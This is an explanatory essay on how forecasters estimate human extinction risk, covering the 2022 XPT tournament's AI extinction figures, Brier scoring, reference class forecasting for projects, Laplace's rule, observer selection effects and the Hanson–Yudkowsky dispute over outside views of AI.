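# Reference Classes and Expert Disagreement in Forecasting Existential Risk

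## What are people estimating when they put a number on human extinction?

In 2022 the median superforecaster in a tournament on threats to humanity put the chance that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median domain expert put it at 3%. Both groups changed their estimates very little after months of debate.

The contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October of that year. Superforecasters are people who finished at the top of earlier forecasting tournaments, which mostly covered political and economic events some months away. The domain experts study or work on the risk in question. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, told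 Rodriguez and Harris (2024) that people in policy debates already assume some level of risk, though hardly any of them state a figure.

Forecasters estimate the probability of human extinction in two main ways, by looking for similar past cases and by adjusting toward what other informed people think. The track records of both methods come from events that happen fairly often. Human extinction has never happened, so it is worth being careful about what a figure like 3% means and which event it refers to.

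### Probability as a degree of belief

People who put a number on human extinction are giving a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly they believe it will happen on the available evidence. Someone who puts 3% on extinction by 2100 is about as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn that holds three red balls and ninety-seven white ones. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the risk of dying in a flood with the risk of a war with North Korea. About one American in 8 million dies in a flood in an average year, a relative frequency calculated by dividing deaths by population. A war with North Korea has no such record, so its probability can only be subjective. Mill and Keynes both doubted that one-off events have probabilities at all. The usual reply is that every event, including a flood, is one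 of a kind if you describe it finely enough.

Words are a poor substitute for numbers when stating a probability. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He seems to have understood the odds to be much better than 30%. Similarly, one person who says "AI risk is high" may mean 2% and another may mean 40%.

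Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, 3% is about 1 to 32, and 0.38% is about 1 to 262. ("1 in 100" is a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.) Odds make it easier to see how far apart the two XPT groups were. Their estimates of 0.38% and 3% differ by 2.6 percentage points, but the odds differ by a factor of about eight. The same gap between 50% and 52.6% would barely change the odds.

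Odds also give the simplest form of Bayes' rule, which fixes how much a piece of evidence ought to change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

A forecaster at the superforecasters' median puts the odds that AI will wipe out humanity at 1 to 262. If she learns something that she would have expected with 40% probability in a world where that happens, and with 5% probability otherwise, her odds rise by a factor of 8. They become 8 to 262, a probability of just under 3%. A single observation of that strength would move a typical superforecaster to the typical expert's view. Evidence that is equally likely in both worlds should not change her estimate, even if it fits the disaster story perfectly.

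A forecaster who starts with a probability of exactly zero for extinction can never raise it in response to evidence, because updating multiplies the starting probability and zero times anything is zero. The lowest superforecaster answer in the XPT data on AI extinction by 2030 is 0. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* objected that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival, though he allowed that rounding might explain the answer.

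People may have trouble estimating probabilities this small. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public, and a reader of its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out a passage in the full report: estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. The two versions also seem to have included different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. He guessed, plausibly, that it would be weaker among tournament participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters are fluent with probabilities.

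### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and so on. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains one day in three, a forecaster could say 33% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be wet. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities on days when it rains than on days when it doesn't.

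The Brier score rewards both. For each possible outcome one takes the distance between the forecast and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the squares. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, work through a forecast of 90%:

- if the event happens, (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02
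- if it does not, (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Answering 50% to everything scores 0.5. The rule is "proper", which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes p and reports q, her expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Raising the answer to sound alarmed, or lowering it to sound sober, makes her score worse on average.

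### Who the superforecasters and the experts are

Superforecasters come from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The team competed in forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. More than two thousand volunteers took part in the project's first year. At the end of that year, the team picked the five best forecasters from each of its twelve experimental conditions. It placed these sixty people, whom it describes as the top 2%, in five elite teams of twelve.

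Superforecasters were picked as the top 2% of volunteers after one year, so some may have been lucky rather than skilled. *Bayesian ranking and selection with applications to field studies, economic mobility* (2022) considers the extreme case, in which all the volunteers were about equally talented and 98% of those picked did not really belong in the top 2%. The second year's results are strong evidence against this. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the first week, when least was known, slightly better than the 0.26 that untrained forecasters working alone managed in the last week. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept the status from one year to the next. Luck cannot explain most of the second-year lead, but some of it surely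 came from working in teams with other strong forecasters, so the scores do not measure individual talent alone.

The harder problem is that superforecasters showed their skill on short-term questions with less extreme probabilities. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. A typical one was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. An XPT forecast for 2100 covers 78 years, about 280 times as long as the average question, and the answers are well below 10%. Nobody has tested superforecasters on that kind of task, as Hadshar and her co-authors from the institute's staff acknowledge.

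"Domain expert" is a looser label. Karger describes the XPT's experts as people who publish on a particular risk, such as nuclear war or AI, or who work in the relevant industry and have a strong record on its frontier questions. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. Unlike superforecasters, who have proven accurate on other subjects over short periods, the experts have proven knowledge of the subject but faced no test of accuracy. The 3% figure is the median estimate of only 29 AI experts.

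### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Karger's team spent about six months on definitions before the tournament opened. They had found writers in the earlier AI risk literature using the same terms for everything from public annoyance with AI to human extinction. They settled on two events for the XPT. A *catastrophe* kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million people. *Extinction* means that the human population falls below 5,000.

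The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) supplied the best-known estimates before the XPT, defines an *existential catastrophe* as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity in three years, after which the world rebuilt, would be a catastrophe but neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny over eight billion people would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. If 4,000 people survived a disaster and their descendants repopulated the planet, the XPT would count it as extinction, but Ord presumably would not count it as existential.

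Even "catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that Bostrom and Ćirković once proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population.

These differences can change an estimate as much as a change of forecaster does. For AI, the XPT superforecasters' median by 2100 was 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, a factor of between five and six. For nuclear war, their medians were 4% and 0.074%, a factor of more than fifty. No fixed ratio therefore converts one kind of estimate into the other. The ratio depends on how the forecaster thinks the disaster would unfold, and in particular on whether anything would keep hunting the survivors.

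Hadshar lists the XPT figures for AI alongside several older estimates, including those from Ord, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the forecasting platform Metaculus, and a conference survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

| Source of the estimate | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% |
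| Metaculus | An AI failure cuts the population by more than 95% | 2100 | 1.9% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Superintelligent AI leads to extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2070 | 5% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 10% |

We can't rank these people from calm to alarmed by the last column alone. Ord's event is broader than the XPT's and his deadline is twenty years later, so he could hold his 10% and still accept a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, for example if he expects most of the danger to lie in futures where people survive without control of their fate. Sometimes the definitions do permit an inference. A fall in population of more than 95% could leave as many as 400 million people alive, so it is a much easier condition to meet than a fall below 5,000. Anyone who puts 1.9% on the first must put no more than that on the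 second. So if the Metaculus crowd read the two questions as being about the same causes, it was less worried than the XPT's experts.

Casual usage is even looser, and many quoted values of "P(doom)", short for probability of doom, don't specify an event or a date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, traces how the term went mainstream. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, was more specific when he wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%.

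### The outside view and the inside view

Suppose a city wants to know whether its new tram line will open on time. It could start from how often comparable tram lines opened on time. This is the outside view; the comparable projects form the reference class, and the share that opened on time is the base rate. The inside view works from the particulars of the project, such as its contractor, soil and budget. Tetlock's advice, as Kokotajlo summarises it, is to anchor on the outside view first and then adjust for the particulars. This is difficult when no past case closely resembles the present one. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a precedent of sorts, but it is a single case from 1962, under quite different conditions, and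 human extinction lacks even one such precedent.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts was to tie them to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. As Harford remarks, this is not wholly satisfactory for forecasts of human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts or collect a prize.

If humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% was the better estimate. The Brier scores would be about 0.00003 for the superforecasters and 0.0018 for the experts, on a scale that runs to 2. The superforecasters' estimate implies a 99.62% chance of survival and the experts' implies 97%, a ratio of 1.03. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would end the century 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.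 There is only one case to observe, and telling a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk takes a long run of similar cases.

Karger points out that most of the evidence on how to elicit forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. He concedes that this alone may have made the XPT's figures too high or too low.

Researchers have looked for something other than extinction to score. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of increasing size, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of losses. If one of the smaller disasters happens, people will still be alive to record it. For its questions beyond 2030, the XPT paid participants partly for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This method produces a winner within months, but it cannot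 detect an error that everybody shares.

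## How does a forecaster turn a reference class into a probability?

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out a five-step procedure for combining the outside view with the inside view. They had ordinary forecasts in mind, such as how many copies a novel will sell or how long a building project will take. Records of similar cases exist for such questions, and the forecaster eventually learns whether she was right.

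They think forecasters rely far too much on the particulars of the case. A builder asked for a completion date will think through the work but leave out strikes, late deliveries and freak weather, because each is unlikely. But if twenty independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying the job, the chance of at least one delay is 64%. The completion times of earlier buildings already reflect such delays, including those with causes nobody would have thought to list.

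### The five steps

Suppose a firm wants to know how long a new software system will take to build.

1. Choose the reference class. The firm could use its own past systems or large software projects everywhere. A broad class supplies more cases, but many of them will have little in common with this one.
2. Find out how the class turned out. Say that comparable systems took 60 months on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 months.
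3. Make an intuitive estimate. Going by the plan and the staff, the project manager guesses 20 months.
4. Judge how predictable the outcome is. The measure is the correlation between such guesses and what happens, which is 0 if the guesses are useless and 1 if they are perfect. If the firm has no record of past guesses, the manager can ask herself how often she would correctly pick which of two projects will finish first. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a rough figure, so an answer of 65% means a correlation of about 0.3.
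5. Shrink the intuitive estimate toward the class average.

The last step uses this formula:

corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − class average)

For the software system, the estimate is 60 + 0.3 × (20 − 60) = 48 months. The manager's best estimate would be 60 months for every project if her guesses had no correlation with outcomes, and her original 20 months for this one if they were perfect.

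People seldom shrink their estimates this way. Kahneman and Tversky describe an editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of those he has read. He will probably predict that its sales will also be in the top 5%, even though he would admit that book sales are very hard to predict.

Multiplying by the correlation is correct only if the guesses vary about as much from case to case as the outcomes do. Someone who has already moderated her guess would overcorrect by shrinking it again. To check, the editor can compare the share of manuscripts that impressed him more than this one with the share of books that sold more copies than he predicts for it. If the two shares are about equal, he has not yet moderated his guess.

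The 48 months is a best guess, and to get a probability the manager also needs the spread around it. Under the usual statistical assumptions, this is the spread of the class times √(1 − correlation²), here 20 × 0.95, or about 19 months. If completion times follow a bell curve, the chance of finishing within 36 months is about 26%, compared with 12% from the class alone. The particulars more than double the probability, even though they narrow the range of likely outcomes by only about 5%.

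### The curriculum project

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how much longer the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten more years. Asked whether the present team was better than those, he said it was probably slightly below average.

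The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later. Schools hardly ever used the result.

The expert knew the other teams' record but did not think of it when he wrote down his own estimate. His answer also shows why the distribution matters as well as the average. A team that gives up has no completion time, so the class has no meaningful average to shrink toward. The forecaster has to estimate separately the chance that the team finishes at all (60%) and how long it will take if it does (seven to ten years). The story is weak evidence for the method because it concerns one project and a class that one man put together from memory.

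### Cost uplifts for transport projects

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi built a better reference class for the UK Department for Transport in 2004. They collected the records of completed roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, and measured how far each project had run over its estimated cost. Kahneman and Tversky had recommended this measure. A motorway and a footpath have very different costs, but their planners may make similar percentage errors.

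An uplift is the percentage a planner adds to a cost estimate to have a given chance of staying within budget. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) recalculated the uplifts from a much larger set of projects. The figures below apply to a project at the final decision to build.

| Type of project | Past projects, 2004 | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance | Past projects, 2020 | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
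|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

In the 2004 data, 80% of road projects overran by 32% or less. If a new motorway has an estimated cost of £100 million, a budget of £132 million therefore has an 80% chance of being enough, provided the motorway resembles the roads in the reference class. If the department will accept an even chance of an overrun, it can budget £115 million. A department with many projects can accept those odds because savings on one road help to pay for overruns on another.

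The uplifts leave out steps three to five. Planners may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the planners of the earlier projects. In effect, the department assumes that a team's confidence in its budget is uncorrelated with the size of its overrun. This assumption is harsh, but Flyvbjerg thinks some planners deliberately lower their estimates to win funding, and an uplift corrects for that as well as for honest optimism.

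Consultants first used the uplifts in October 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk, for a total of about £320 million. Using the rail uplifts, the consultants calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million to have an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million to have an 80% chance. They concluded that £320 million was optimistic.

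The 2020 figures would have led them to a different conclusion about the same tram. The median rail project in the larger class overran by 19%, less than half the 2004 figure, so an allowance of 25% would have had a slightly better than even chance of covering the overrun. Forty-six railways were too few to estimate even the median reliably, although the subject was well documented and the outcome had a clear measure.

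### Laplace's rule for rare events

Sometimes the question is whether something will happen at all, and it has never happened in the record. Suppose you have taken a new train to work on ten mornings and the operator has never cancelled it. The observed rate of cancellations is zero, but you would be rash to put the chance of a cancellation tomorrow at exactly zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for such cases. If an event occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it occurs on the next trial is

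(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For the train, this gives 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. If the train had been cancelled on one of the ten mornings, the probability would be 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%.

The rule assumes that every cancellation rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The true rate is then like a point dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each morning another point lands at random on the line, and the operator cancels the train if that point falls to the left of the true rate. After ten mornings, eleven points divide the line into twelve gaps. Since you know only the order of the points, tomorrow's point is equally likely to land in any gap. There have been no cancellations, so only one gap lies to the left of the true rate, and the chance of a cancellation tomorrow is 1 in 12.

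When the record is short, the answer depends on what you count as a trial. If you count working weeks, the ten mornings are two trials without a cancellation, and the rule gives a 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, chance of a cancellation next week. If you count mornings, the same assumptions give a 31% chance of at least one cancellation in the next five. After two hundred mornings without a cancellation, the two methods agree to within a tenth of a percentage point, at about 2.4%.

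The rule also leaves out what the forecaster knows about causes. Laplace applied it to the sunrise, but added that someone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. Similarly, a commuter who hears that the drivers have called a strike should no longer rely on the 8% estimate.

### Tests on building projects

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Most of the later tests come from construction. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference-class forecasts with two standard methods on 56 construction projects. One was Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the plan many times with random delays and costs. The other was earned value management, which projects the final cost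 and date from progress so far. The reference-class forecasts were the most accurate for both cost and time. The narrowest class, projects from the same company, gave the best cost forecasts.

In a larger test, Bayram and Al-Jibouri used three quarters of 420 Turkish building projects as the reference class and forecast the costs of the rest. Their forecasts were closer to the final costs than the contract prices were, though how much closer depended on how they measured the error. Of the several methods they compared, reference class forecasting did best before the design was complete, but simple regression did better afterward, presumably because the details of the building were more informative by then.

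Some results are less favourable. Walczak and Majchrzak tried the method on 65 projects at a chemical company and concluded that it suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. For infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, Allaheim and colleagues got better forecasts from a model that related overruns to their causes than from a plain reference class. In two small studies, of a bridge and of eight car plants, combining the class record with the details of the project worked better than using either alone. These two results support Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure over the simpler uplifts.

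These accounts come from a review by Oxford Global Projects, which holds the database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's work and so has a stake in the method. One success listed in the review is that higher budgets and longer schedules make wind farms more likely to finish on budget and on time, but even arbitrary increases would do that. The tests that compare forecasts with final costs are much better evidence, and on the whole they support using reference classes, at least early in a project.

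### Tests in forecasting tournaments

Political questions are closer to the ones that superforecasters answer. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of experiments at the Good Judgment Project. The project randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or a course of less than an hour on probabilistic reasoning. The course taught them to look for comparison classes (another name for reference classes), average different estimates and watch for common biases. The results below cover people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in the year. A lower Brier score means more accurate forecasts.

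| Year | Untrained people | Mean Brier score | Trained people | Mean Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is good evidence that the training worked, and the gain is impressive for an hour's effort. It is much weaker evidence that comparison classes caused the improvement, because another 113 people took a different course in the first year and also improved, by 11%. That course taught them to question assumptions and to imagine best and worst cases, and comparison classes were not among its main principles.

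Chang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different parts of the training using data from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick boxes for the principles behind each forecast. Forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked had an average error score of 0.17, against 0.37 for those with no box ticked. But forecasters chose when to tick a box, and they may have ticked the comparison-class box mainly where good records existed. Forecasts with the "post-mortem" box ticked scored 1.04, by far the worst, probably because people write post-mortems after they have got something wrong, not because reviewing mistakes makes them less accurate.

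People are also poor judges of their own reasoning, so Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues examined forecasters' written explanations in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022). One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The researchers trained a program to distinguish explanations like the second from those like the first, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings.

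They then compared each person's average score with that person's accuracy. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid online workers, who had written 27,507 explanations, and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project data, which cover 69,263 forecasts. In the second dataset, comparison classes predicted accuracy better than any other feature of the writing they measured.

A correlation of 0.32 means that the use of comparison classes accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and 0.18 means about 3%. Some of this may reflect effort instead, since longer explanations scored much higher on the measure and people who write more may simply work harder. But the length of the explanations predicted accuracy less well than the comparison-class score did, so effort probably doesn't explain all of it. The second data set also mixes superforecasters with everyone else, and the two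 groups differ in many ways. Still, good forecasters tend to look for comparison classes, and the construction tests give some reason to think that this helps them.

### Conditions for success

When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky report that in most studies it fell outside more than 25% of the time, but that weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature got the proportion almost exactly right. They think this is because the same weather patterns keep recurring and forecasters learn the outcome a day later, so they can count how often each pattern leads to each result.

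Few forecasters work under such favorable conditions, but the other successes came under partly similar ones. Past cases were plentiful. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few, so it advises using worldwide data for rail costs when there are only 18 British projects. The process was also fairly stable. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost estimates over seventy years, so old overruns remain a guide to new ones. Feedback was quick in the tournaments, where questions typically closed within months. It is slow for someone planning a railway, but researchers can make up for this by studying hundreds of finished ones.

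Kahneman and Tversky thought some questions did not meet these conditions. Their example was predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found, where the expert has little or no relevant record to use and must rely on the particulars of the case alone. Flyvbjerg, who is far more enthusiastic about the outside view, concedes that it may fail to predict outcomes beyond all historical precedent. Human extinction is such an outcome, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for it has to count something other than past human extinctions.

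## Which reference class fits an event that has never happened?

In 1866 the English logician John Venn pointed out that any single event belongs to countless classes, which can suggest different probabilities for it. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, is deciding whether to go. Both figures could be accurate, but he can't work out from them how consumptive Englishmen fare there.

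The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works when one class sits inside another, as the drivers of Leeds sit inside the drivers of Britain. It doesn't help with Smith, who is both English and consumptive, because neither of those classes sits inside the other. If we keep narrowing the class, it eventually contains only Smith, and it has no statistics before he goes to Madeira.

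Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (*The reference class problem is your problem too*, 2007) argues that versions of the other main interpretations also face it. Someone who defines probability as degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then she has no reason to prefer an estimate of 3% to one of 0.0001%. If she wants her beliefs to fit frequencies, she has to choose a reference class in which to measure them.

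Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they make so many predictions. They can compare their forecasts with outcomes and drop the classes that produce poor forecasts. Human extinction, however, is an individual case. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small when there are many predictions, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

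### Laplace's rule applied to extinction

Laplace's rule extends easily from the next trial to a longer period. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100, so the chance of extinction by then is 74 ÷ 300,075, or about 0.025%. But someone might think the relevant record began in 1945, with the first nuclear weapons. That gives 81 years without extinction, and the chance becomes 74 ÷ 156, or about 47%.

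| Start of the record | Years without extinction | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the species | 300,000 | 0.025% |
| Early farming | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Start of industrial growth, about 1730 | 296 | 20% |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 47% |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 94% |

Every row applies the same rule to the same fact, that humanity is still here. A forecaster could get the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% by starting the record about 19,400 years ago, or the AI experts' 3% by starting it about 2,400 years ago. As with the commuter's train, the unit of counting matters only when the record is short. Counting in 25-year generations instead of years would leave the 0.025% unchanged but lower the 47% to about 41%.

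The 0.025% figure is flawed because the rule assumes a constant yearly risk. For nearly all of those 300,000 years nobody had nuclear weapons, and *Extinction of the human species* adds that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. The long record is therefore useful for estimating the risk from volcanoes but hardly helps in estimating the risk from AI.

The 47% figure is flawed for a different reason. Laplace's rule starts by treating every level of yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of extinction in the first year. Applied at the start of 1945, it would have given humanity a 1 in 82 chance of reaching 2026, which was far too pessimistic even then. This starting assumption largely determines the answer when there are only 81 years of data, though it hardly matters with 300,000.

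### The missing observers

Nobody could have recorded a human extinction. Humanity would have about a 74% chance of surviving for 300,000 years if the risk of extinction were one in a million a year, and about a 5% chance if it were one in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, surviving that long seems to favour the lower risk by about 15 to 1. But forecasters exist only where humanity has survived, so they would find no past human extinction at either level of risk. If a forecaster takes her own existence for granted, she was certain to find this, and she learns nothing from it about the level of risk. If she counts her existence as part of the evidence, the 15 to 1 ratio stands. Philosophers have not settled which approach is right.

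*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that this selection effect leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. The effect can also distort the record of disasters that fell short of extinction. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago had to be in a narrow range of sizes to produce the mass extinction that eventually led to humans. According to one speculative hypothesis, the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago cut the human population to around a thousand. If a slightly larger eruption would have killed everyone, people alive today could not find one in their species' past.

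One way to avoid this effect is to use evidence that people would have found whether the risk to humans was high or low. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses such evidence to derive a limit on the frequency of cosmic catastrophes. The limit covers only disasters unrelated to human activity, so it doesn't help estimate the risk from AI.

### Five classes and their base rates

**Natural extinctions.** Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the more cautious figure of 200,000 years of human survival. They conclude that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. A species would have a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years at an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, and less than a one-in-a-million chance at 1 in 14,000. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 amounts to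 about 0.09% over 74 years. They think survivorship bias is unlikely to affect these limits, which also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals. The comparison with mammals is useful because humans can survive to observe other species' extinctions. This is convincing as a limit on natural risk, but it does not limit the risk from dangers that our ancestors never faced.

**Failed predictions of doom.** Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, notes that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. Even taken at face value, this record does not imply a probability of zero. After 200 failed prophecies, for example, Laplace's rule would give the next one about a 0.5% chance of being right. The selection effect is also most severe here, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Most of the prophets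 also proposed no mechanism that anyone could examine. Their record is a good reason to distrust prophets, but it is weak evidence about the hazard itself.

**Transformative technologies.** In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of abrupt jumps to faster growth and suggests that machine intelligence could cause another. Humanity came through the arrival of farming and of industry, but two cases are little evidence of safety. After two trials without a disaster, Laplace's rule gives a 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, chance of disaster in the next. The comparison is also weak in the most important respect, because ploughs and steam engines could not make their own plans.

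One possible reference class is earlier AI hype. AI researchers have been trying to match human intelligence since 1956, and many of them expected to succeed long ago. If this record implies that human-level AI is still far away, it also implies a low risk by 2100. But we would expect a long run of failures before any difficult technology arrives. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculates that the failures up to 2020 are only weak evidence against success by 2036. This class also covers only whether advanced AI will arrive, not what happens if it does.

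One possible reference class is species displaced by more capable ones, since people worried about AI often point to what humans have done to other animals. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts about 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900, and puts the natural rate at about nine in 150 years for the 29,400 species it evaluated. The losses far exceed the natural rate, but they come to less than 2% of the species in roughly 120 years, or about 1.1% per 74 years. If we narrow the class to other human species, such as the Neanderthals, the rate is 100%, although researchers disagree about how far *Homo sapiens* was responsible. Both versions are imperfect matches for AI. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than most species that have died out, and we design AI systems and try to train them to be helpful, whereas Neanderthals had no such control over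 *Homo sapiens*. On the other hand, future AI systems might surpass us by more than we surpass any animal.

### Reference class tennis

Hanson argued for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about whether an outside view of AI is possible at all. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view requires past cases that are almost interchangeable with the new one. Yudkowsky thought Kahneman's curriculum team met this condition because the class of similar teams was obvious. Hanson considered the requirement much too strict. He suggested collecting predictions of events that someone had called unprecedented and seeing how many came true. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find when he chose that class, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead.

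In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and describes three positions. A user of the forum LessWrong had classed an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. Hanson classed it with the great jumps in economic growth, and projected that after the next one the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life, after which anyone expecting business as usual would have looked absurdly cautious.

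He also argued that much of the outside view's authority comes from experiments on tasks like homework, in which students who expect to finish ten days early repeatedly finish one day early. He thought those results justify ignoring a student who insists that this time will be different, but not ignoring arguments about AI because of what happened after the invention of farming. For unprecedented events, he recommended thinking through the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

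Hanson answered that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was not trying to end the discussion. He sees the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. He stays near the outside end because he thinks new theories are "way too easy" to generate, so people should test them on familiar subjects before applying them to remote ones (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2013, *Model Combination and Adjustment*).

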